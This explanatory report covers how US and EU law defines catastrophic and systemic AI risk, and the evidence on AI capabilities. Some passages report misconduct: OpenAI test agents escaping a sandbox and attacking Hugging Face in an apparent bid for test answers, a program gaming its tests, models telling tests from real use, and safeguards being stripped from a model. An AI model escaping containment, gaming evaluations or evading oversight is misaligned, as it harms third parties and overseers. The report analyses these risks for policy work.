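# Catastrophic and Systemic Risks from Advanced AI, and How Law Might Address Them

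## Advanced AI and the tools of law

General-purpose AI models are programs that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding and answering scientific questions. Companies build them into many products. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and a small number of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and the heads of those companies have argued over whether such models could cause a catastrophe, whether they could slowly damage societies, and what the law should do about either risk.

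The models have improved so quickly that the argument has changed as it went on. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on research published before December 2025, cited an estimate that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in complexity about every seven months. An agent is an AI system that plans and uses tools with little human supervision. By late 2025 agents could reliably finish some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. At the estimated rate of growth, figures from 2025 understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

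### How a model acquires its abilities

A model acquires these abilities through training, rather than from programmers writing them in line by line. It consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. As Bengio and colleagues describe the process, developers first gather an immense amount of text, images and other data. Pre-training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the mistake and adjusts the weights to make similar mistakes less likely. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold patterns that nobody specified. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a checker confirms as correct. Finally, they connect it to other software, such as a chat window,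 filters and a web browser.

A finished model's abilities may therefore differ considerably from the task it was trained on. The American law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin give the example of ChatGPT in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). OpenAI trained it on language, and people later found that it played chess well. A developer therefore cannot simply give a regulator a list of everything its product does. Testing reveals some of a model's abilities, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

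Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers, its users or society intend. Even stating the goal is hard. Arbel and colleagues describe GenProg, an experimental program for repairing software. When its developers used it to improve a sorting routine, it made the routine return an empty list, which is technically in order. When they used it to make a program's output match a test file, it deleted the file. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to drafting a contract. An instruction to paint the house white doesn't mention the windows, the cat or the painters' wages, and no drafter can think of every omission. GenProg was far simpler than a frontier model, so the example illustrates the difficulty but isn't evidence of how often today's systems go wrong.

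An AI system could carry out its owner's intentions perfectly and still injure everyone else, much as a company can break environmental law to increase its shareholders' profits. Arbel and colleagues also make this comparison, and they regard much of existing law, from tax to criminal law, as an old attempt to align people and firms with the wider community.

### Why laws count computing power

A law about frontier models has to define which models it covers. Legislators have mostly done this by the number of arithmetic operations used in training (floating-point operations, or FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York law set the threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at more than 10^26. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024),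 a California bill archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, defines a large computing cluster as one capable of 10^20 operations per second. Running constantly at that speed, which real training runs do not sustain, a cluster would pass the EU threshold in about 28 hours and the California and New York threshold in just under 12 days.

The reasoning behind the number comes from scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the threshold as a first filter that picks out models that might be dangerous, which regulators then examine more closely through capability tests and reports. Computing power is also fairly easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model yet to test. *The California Report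 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that advised the state's governor, adds that thresholds commonly exist to spare some firms the cost of compliance.

Training computation is a crude measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and advises against basing high-stakes decisions on it directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes a critic's warning that limits based on it may soon be obsolete, and one reason to think so has since grown stronger. Developers can now improve a model's answers after training by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. The second model would fall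 below every limit now in force, because none of them counts computation at the time of use.

California's 2025 statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. A developer therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one large training run into several small ones, though it can still rely on heavy computation when the model is used. The statute also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the figures come from the developers themselves, which is a further weakness. The threshold is still serviceable for deciding which companies must answer questions, but falling below it is a poor reason to think a model safe.

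### Before harm and after it

Lawmakers can intervene before harm occurs by setting rules for building and testing a model, requiring official approval before its release, or making the developer disclose what it knows about the risks. They can also act after harm occurs, through penalties and through liability, which makes the responsible party compensate the victims.

*Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), sets out what should guide the choice between preventing harm and responding after it occurs. Prevention is more valuable when the harm is irreversible or arrives too quickly for a remedy to matter, as with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. But officials must predict the harm, which is hard for a technology with so many uses, and a rule based on a bad prediction may burden a lot of harmless work. Waiting lets legislators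 learn from real events, but people are injured in those events. Developers pay first for preventive measures and usually pass the cost on to customers, whereas under the wait-and-respond approach victims bear the injury first and then have to sue.

The distinction between legal tools that act before harm and those that act after it is blurry. Liability comes after the harm, but a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. Penalties can also apply before anyone is hurt. For example, California can fine a developer for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

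In the United States, several bodies can make such law. Congress can pass statutes for the whole country, and these can displace state law (preemption). The president can direct federal agencies by executive order, though the next president can withdraw the order. Each state legislature passes its own statutes, and state courts develop most of the law on compensation for injuries, case by case. In the EU, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopt regulations, such as the AI Act, that apply directly in every member state. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Claims for damages go mostly to national courts.

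### From an open statement to statutes

The fear that AI might endanger humanity is much older than any of these laws, but it reached mainstream politics in 2023. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The worry was hard to dismiss as fringe when some of the signatories had a great deal to lose from regulation, but the statement gave no probability of extinction and proposed no law.

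In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Legal scholars had written mainly about particular uses of AI, such as self-driving cars or copying by algorithms. In their 2024 article, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argued that this focus was too narrow, and that governments should regulate AI as a technology, from research and training onward, as well as its uses. They call this "systemic regulation" because of the level at which the rules apply. It covers present harms such as discrimination as well as remote ones.

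They give four reasons. First, they think many of the risks are inherent in the technology and so exist wherever it is used. Second, passing a separate law for each risk would be slow and leave gaps because there are so many. Third, general-purpose models can do things their makers did not intend, and they are hard to contain once copies circulate. Fourth, new harms will appear that legislators did not foresee, and oversight of development may catch some of them. In an MIT experiment that illustrates the containment problem, researchers spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The altered model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. The professors add that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

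They want agencies and courts to share the work, with oversight before release and enforcement after it. They propose strict rules or prohibition for systems that improve themselves, open-source models, and systems with access to a wide range of physical tools.

An IBM executive had urged Congress in 2023 to regulate only the applications instead. Curl and Rozenshtein do not take a side, but their analysis partly supports that position. They find that rules become less precise the further they are from the final use, and that policy works better the more exactly it identifies a harm and the party best placed to prevent it. The four reasons hold up unevenly against this analysis. A rule about hiring can deal with discrimination that results when an employer uses a model to sort job applicants. But a person who wants help with a weapon will ignore any rule about use, and nobody can recall a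 model whose weights are public, so the argument for placing duties on developers is much stronger in those cases.

California's legislature tried something close to systemic regulation in 2024. SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. The bill forbade release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm, and it required yearly outside audits starting in 2026.

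Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". That is an argument for covering more models. But he also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it for something risky, which is an argument for covering less. Both objections reflect a wish to judge systems by their actual risks, including the setting in which people use them. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that action was needed, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe.

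Earlier in 2024, the EU had adopted its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk and report serious incidents. The American statutes that followed were milder than SB 1047 would have been. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the shutdown requirement and the ban on risky releases. It mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), calls California the first state to regulate frontier developers directly. *What is California's AI safety law*, from the think tank Brookings, interprets the statute as a way to gather evidence for later regulation in the absence of congressional action. New York followed with its RAISE Act. These two state laws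 are a small part of American AI law. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, almost 150 of which passed, on subjects including deepfakes and biased decisions.

### Three claims to keep apart

People who call for laws to address these risks usually make three claims. The first is that AI could cause sudden disaster, either because someone misuses a model to build a weapon or because a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. The second is that AI could also cause gradual harm, without any single identifiable event, as jobs disappear, trust in information declines and power becomes concentrated among fewer people. The third is that legislators should respond now.

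The call for law does not follow from the other two claims. A reader may accept that a disaster could happen but think it too unlikely to legislate for, or think that the proposed statute would not prevent it. Arbel and colleagues do not consider a large-scale calamity likely, but they still favour precaution. Someone else may find the disaster scenarios far-fetched and still want laws against gradual harms. Timing is a separate difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly and evidence about their effects arrives late, so governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

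## What laws mean by catastrophic and systemic risk

Legislators have to define the harm they want to prevent, and their definition determines which dangers a developer must look for. American statutes on frontier models use the term "catastrophic risk", while EU law uses "systemic risk". The two terms overlap only partly, and economists and AI researchers use "systemic risk" in other senses.

### California's definition, piece by piece

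SB 53 packs its definition into one long sentence. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's creation, storage, use or release of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

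- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

In negligence law, "foreseeable" roughly means that a reasonable person in the same position could have anticipated the harm. "Material" means significant enough to matter. The statute defines neither word and sets no minimum probability, so a developer that puts the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack at one in ten thousand has no threshold to compare that estimate with. Foreseeability is also an awkward test for a technology whose abilities sometimes surprise its developers. The definition excludes dangers that nobody could have anticipated, though each published warning makes it harder for developers to claim ignorance.

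The model need not be the only cause of the harm. When a terrorist releases a virus, for example, a model has contributed materially if it got the terrorist past a step that would otherwise have failed, but not if it only tidied up the terrorist's notes. The statute gives no test for the many cases in between.

Fifty deaths is a low bar for a word like "catastrophic", since one airliner crash can kill more. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. The $1 billion property threshold is harder to apply. It covers intangible property, so the destruction of data could count. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion, but much of that was lost business, and it is unclear whether lost sales are "damage to, or loss of, property". The *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) from the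 Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, notes that a fall in share prices does not count. Without that rule, a cyberattack on a large listed company might pass $1 billion through the drop in its share price alone.

The requirement of a single incident excludes harm that builds up from many small events. SB 53 does not define "incident", but one release of a virus that keeps killing people for two years would presumably qualify. The requirement seems to apply to deaths and injuries as well as property damage, although a lawyer might argue that it limits only property damage, because the phrase comes directly after those words. The list of weapons, crimes and loss of control is attached to the same phrase, so under that narrower reading the law would cover biological weapons only for the property damage they cause, which the legislature can hardly have intended.

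The list covers a cyberattack that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. It does not cover an attack in which a human hacker directs the model, unless the model also evades someone's control. Yet the legislature's findings, at the start of the statute, name "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks from malicious use.

SB 53 then excludes some risks. The first exclusion covers information that people can already find in much the same form outside a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably exempts military and intelligence work. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute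 to the harm, which adds little to the main definition. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators added the exclusions for public information, share prices and federal activity during the bill's passage, and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk".

### From New York's "critical harm" to a shared definition

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill that became the RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. The harm could come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. This included any crime in the state's penal law that required intent,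 recklessness or gross negligence.

The bill also expressly addressed harm inflicted by someone other than the developer. Such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

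Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed the original text and adopted California's definition almost word for word. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the two definitions as identical. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

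The switch widened the definition in some ways and narrowed it in others. An attack that injures 60 people now counts, and so does a disaster in which a model evades control without committing any crime. But the original bill didn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so it could cover harm that accumulates. It also covered many more crimes. Suppose a model acting alone started a fire that destroyed $2 billion of property and killed nobody. The original wording could have covered the fire as arson, but the current wording covers it only if the model also evaded control or used a cyberattack to start it.

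FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the Great American AI Act, a draft federal statute, largely follows the states' definition of catastrophic risk. So does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

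The FRONTIER bill keeps California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, its single-incident requirement and its three exclusions, and it writes the rule about share prices into the definition of property. Its list of weapons differs from California's in two ways. It adds cyber weapons, which would close much of the gap for attacks that people direct, and it replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available". The second change may matter more than it seems, because the test becomes whether people could get the help elsewhere rather than how good the help is. If anyone can download a free model that gives the same help, a developer could argue that the help is publicly available. The bill's separate exclusion for public information rules out that argument by disregarding what other foundation models provide, but the phrase in the weapons list has no such qualification.

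### Catastrophe and extinction

None of these definitions mentions extinction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's prospects, which is far above the statutory threshold. The world's population is more than 160 million times the 50 people in SB 53's threshold. Covid-19 killed many millions of people without coming close to causing human extinction.

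People often argue about catastrophic and existential risk as if they were the same. Evidence that a model could help to kill 51 people does very little to show that AI could kill everyone. Nor is doubt about extinction, by itself, a reason to oppose a law with a threshold of 51 people. Existential risk also includes outcomes that neither state's definition of catastrophic risk would cover. For example, a government that used AI to make its rule permanent might deprive humanity of most of its prospects without killing anyone or damaging any property.

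### Three meanings of systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one failure will spread through a whole system. A bank that collapses cannot repay the banks that lent to it. Those lenders sell assets quickly to raise cash, which lowers prices and weakens institutions that had no dealings with the failed bank. A medium-sized firm with many creditors can pose more systemic risk than a larger one with few. AI could add to the danger if many banks relied on one model and it made the same mistake for all of them at once.

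Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk by three elements. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model to the products that other companies build on it. A flawed model could spread harm this way much as a failing bank does in financial contagion.

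Article 3(65) is far broader than the American definition because it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. But it is narrower in another respect, because it covers only risks linked to the most advanced capabilities. On a strict reading, a harm that older and weaker models cause just as readily is not a systemic risk.

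The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. This presumption concerns the model rather than the risk, and a developer can try to rebut it by showing that its model lacks those capabilities. The threshold is becoming outdated, since it covers GPT-4, a model from 2023, according to CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or to add tests based on what models can do.

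The *International AI Safety Report* uses "systemic risk" in a third sense, to mean harm from the widespread use of AI across a society, such as damage to employment or to people's ability to think and decide for themselves. In this sense, a harm is systemic when it does not depend on the abilities of any particular model. This is nearly the reverse of the EU definition, which depends on what the most advanced models can do. A European official and a scientist may therefore agree that AI "poses systemic risks" while referring to entirely different dangers.

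### The risks on the EU's list

Article 3(65) is too general to tell an engineer what to test. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Companies are free not to sign it, and Meta declined, but CSET points out that regulators will assume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must always assess:

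- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including help that lets less skilled people attempt them;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, whether or not a person directs them;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

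Three of the four risks have counterparts in SB 53, but the Code sets no casualty threshold for them. The fourth, manipulation, has no American counterpart, and it can count as a systemic risk even if it involves no crime and hurts nobody.

Civil-society groups objected that the list largely leaves out fundamental rights, even though Article 3(65) names them alongside safety and public health. Early drafts of the Code required every company to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the final version does not. Signatories must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But each company decides whether its own model poses such a risk, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that it doesn't.

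The drafting experts can reply by pointing to the wording of the Act. In their statement on the chapter, they asked the European Commission to say clearly that these duties cover only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Discrimination against job applicants isn't specific to the most advanced models, because a crude program can do it, and the AI Act has separate rules for risky uses such as hiring. This is a fair explanation for leaving out discrimination in hiring, but it works less well for mass surveillance, which is also missing from the list. Better models make it much easier to read and interpret every citizen's messages, and doing so directly threatens privacy and free expression.

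### The Hugging Face breach

Until the summer of 2026, discussion of these definitions relied mostly on hypothetical cases. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. Staff had turned off the safeguards that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

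*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) dates the escape from the sandbox to around July 9. From July 11 to 13, the models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI did not find evidence of the escape until July 18 or 19, and announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible. According to a lawsuit California later filed, about 700 agents were involved (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

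Hugging Face and OpenAI both described the attack as an attempt to get the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. On either account, nobody had told the agents to attack another company.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. The company later said that five customer datasets had been accessed, Xinhua reports. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. It also had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial AI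 models it first tried refused to help because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so it ran a Chinese model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

Covino and colleagues call this the first known case in which an AI system, acting outside its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out an attack from start to finish. They contrast it with an espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, in which Anthropic's Claude did most of the work but Chinese state-sponsored hackers directed it. OpenAI may have had other lapses. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) states that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

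### Five cases

The table shows how the definitions apply to the breach and to four hypothetical cases. In all five cases, the results under the FRONTIER bill would be the same as under the state laws.

| Case | Catastrophic risk (California, New York) | Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Systemic risk (Bengio and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a frontier model's expert help to start a pandemic | Yes, if the help made a material difference and was not already public | Yes, the Code lists biological weapons | No, this is misuse |
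| The Hugging Face breach | The harm was far too small; whether it reveals a larger risk is open to dispute | The type of risk is on the Code's list, under both cyber offence and loss of control | No, this is a malfunction |
| A thousand separate deaths linked to chatbots | No, there is no single incident | Arguable: public health counts, but weaker models may be as dangerous | Yes, if they follow from widespread reliance on chatbots |
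| A decade of lost white-collar work | No | Arguable: harm to society counts, but the Code does not list job losses | Yes, a central example |
| A ruling party lawfully uses AI to entrench itself | No, and lawful federal activity is excluded | Arguable, and stronger if the party manipulates voters on a large scale | Perhaps, if it works through widespread use |

SB 53 covers even the pandemic, the case legislators plainly had in mind, only if the terrorist used a foundation model above the law's training threshold. A specialised program for designing proteins isn't a foundation model, however dangerous it may be, and a smaller general model falls below the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

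The breach fits two of the three descriptions in SB 53, because it was a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and the models evaded their developer's control. It falls short of the law's thresholds for harm, since nobody is known to have been hurt and the five datasets are worth less than $1 billion. But the definition concerns risks, and an event that does little damage can still reveal a risk of much more. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) consider the breach too remote from mass injury or destruction to clearly show an increased catastrophic risk, and they doubt that state law required OpenAI to report it. They are probably right about the reporting duty, which has its own conditions. But the breach matters more to the definition of risk than they allow, because after July 2026 a developer can hardly call it unforeseeable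 that a model under test might escape and attack a third party. It remains uncertain whether such an attack could plausibly harm 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, which depends largely on the target.

SB 53 counts deaths from a single incident, so a thousand deaths that happen one at a time would not meet its threshold, even though the total is 20 times as high. The deaths would probably also fall outside the law's list of conduct, because talking with a suicidal person is neither a weapon nor, in most cases, murder or assault. New York's original bill might have covered some of them, because it did not require a single incident and intentionally helping someone to commit suicide is a crime in that state. A court would still have had to decide whether a chatbot talking with a person acts with "no meaningful human intervention".

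Lost work may fall outside a legal definition of catastrophic risk, however large the loss. If a million people each earned $10,000 less a year, they would lose $10 billion a year, ten times the property threshold. But future wages are hard to describe as property, and no identifiable incident would have caused the loss. The EU definition is more likely to cover such losses because it includes harm to society as a whole. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the losses were specific to the most advanced models, and cheaper or older models might cause many of them.

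The entrenched ruling party is the hardest outcome for all the definitions to cover, because nobody dies, nothing is destroyed, and the model does exactly what its user wants. If the party controls the federal government and stays within the law, SB 53 would exclude the risk even if people did die. But a party that controls the legislature can change what is lawful. Of the five outcomes, only this one and the worst kind of pandemic could plausibly be existential, yet this one falls far outside the American definition.

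### Why a legislator might want a narrow definition

Part of the explanation is political. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Newsom signed SB 53 only after its supporters had softened it under industry pressure. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told KQED that the aim had been to give Newsom a meaningful bill "that he would sign". A definition that included job losses and election influence would have drawn more opposition.

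There are also reasons of principle. A company facing penalties needs to know what it must look for. Engineers can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but no test before release will show how it will affect employment over ten years. A developer is also the wrong party to hold responsible for many slow harms, because they depend on what thousands of employers, voters and officials choose to do. Bengio and colleagues' sense of systemic risk is helpful for describing such harms, but it doesn't identify anyone a court could hold responsible.

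A broad definition can also give officials too much power. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If that term covered threats to social stability or sound public debate, a secretary could use it against a model whose answers embarrassed the government, and a law meant to protect democracy would help entrench the ruling party. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk, so the more harms Congress included in the definition, the fewer states could address with such duties.

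These arguments are strongest for heavy measures such as stop orders, and much weaker for a duty to send the government a short report. Arnold and Llerena likewise recommend broad categories for light duties and narrow ones for burdensome duties. California and New York instead base much of their duty to report incidents on the same high thresholds. The FRONTIER bill partly separates light measures from heavy ones. It would make any loss of control of a frontier model reportable, with or without victims, but would reserve emergency orders for catastrophic risk.

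## The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe has four premises:

1. AI systems are gaining abilities sufficient for mass harm.
2. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse or loss of control.
3. Competition leads developers to build and release the systems anyway.
4. Some of the resulting harm would be too large or too fast to repair.

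If all four premises are true, a catastrophe is a real possibility, though the premises don't show how likely it is or how soon it might come. The arguments about misuse and loss of control both rely on these premises, but in different forms.

| Premise | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model gets a person past a step at which they would have failed | The system can carry out a harmful plan itself and keep people from stopping it |
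| Prevention | Safeguards fail, or someone strips them from a model with public weights | Training gives the system aims that nobody intended, and security measures don't contain it |
| Competition | Makes a careless release more likely, but one careless developer is enough | Explains why developers would carry on after warnings |
| Repair | A virus spreads faster than doctors can respond | The system does lasting damage before anyone regains control |

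Misuse also requires somebody who wants to kill on a large scale. Such people are rare, but they exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It failed despite having money and trained scientists, and attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas instead. Loss of control could happen without anyone intending harm, but the AI system would have to be far more capable, because no human would be helping with the tasks it couldn't do.

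### What AI systems can do

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, produces the most widely discussed measurement of AI ability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) devised the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve for each model, which in simplified form is:

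P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, which the model may finish in minutes.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate equivalent to tenfold growth in a year.

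The trend is more reliable than any single time-horizon estimate. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the calculation under different assumptions, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans two minutes are hardly easier for an AI than tasks that take them thirty. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early growth less impressive, but the recent growth has all been beyond 30 minutes.

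A more damaging objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Naam compared projections from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI observed and 41 times those Google observed. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's own update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

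Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do 27 hours of ordinary office work. But the in-house figures are rising quickly too. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents independently completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Reliability also matters less to an attacker than to an employer. A hacking agent that succeeds one time in five has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and the attacker may lose very little from a failed attempt.

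The evidence on cyberattacks is fairly strong. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that by March 2026 Anthropic had found "nation-state-level hacking ability" in its model Mythos. They could be expected to believe this, so it is more telling that Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who reject most forecasts of AI catastrophe, are also concerned about hacking. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say agents may soon make cyberattacks widespread, and they call for urgent action. They single out hacking because an agent can do all of it without human help. Whether such an attack would kill anyone depends on its target.

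The biological risk is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons, but this doesn't show that the models would provide such help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory, in which 153 novices were given either AI models or only the internet for tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

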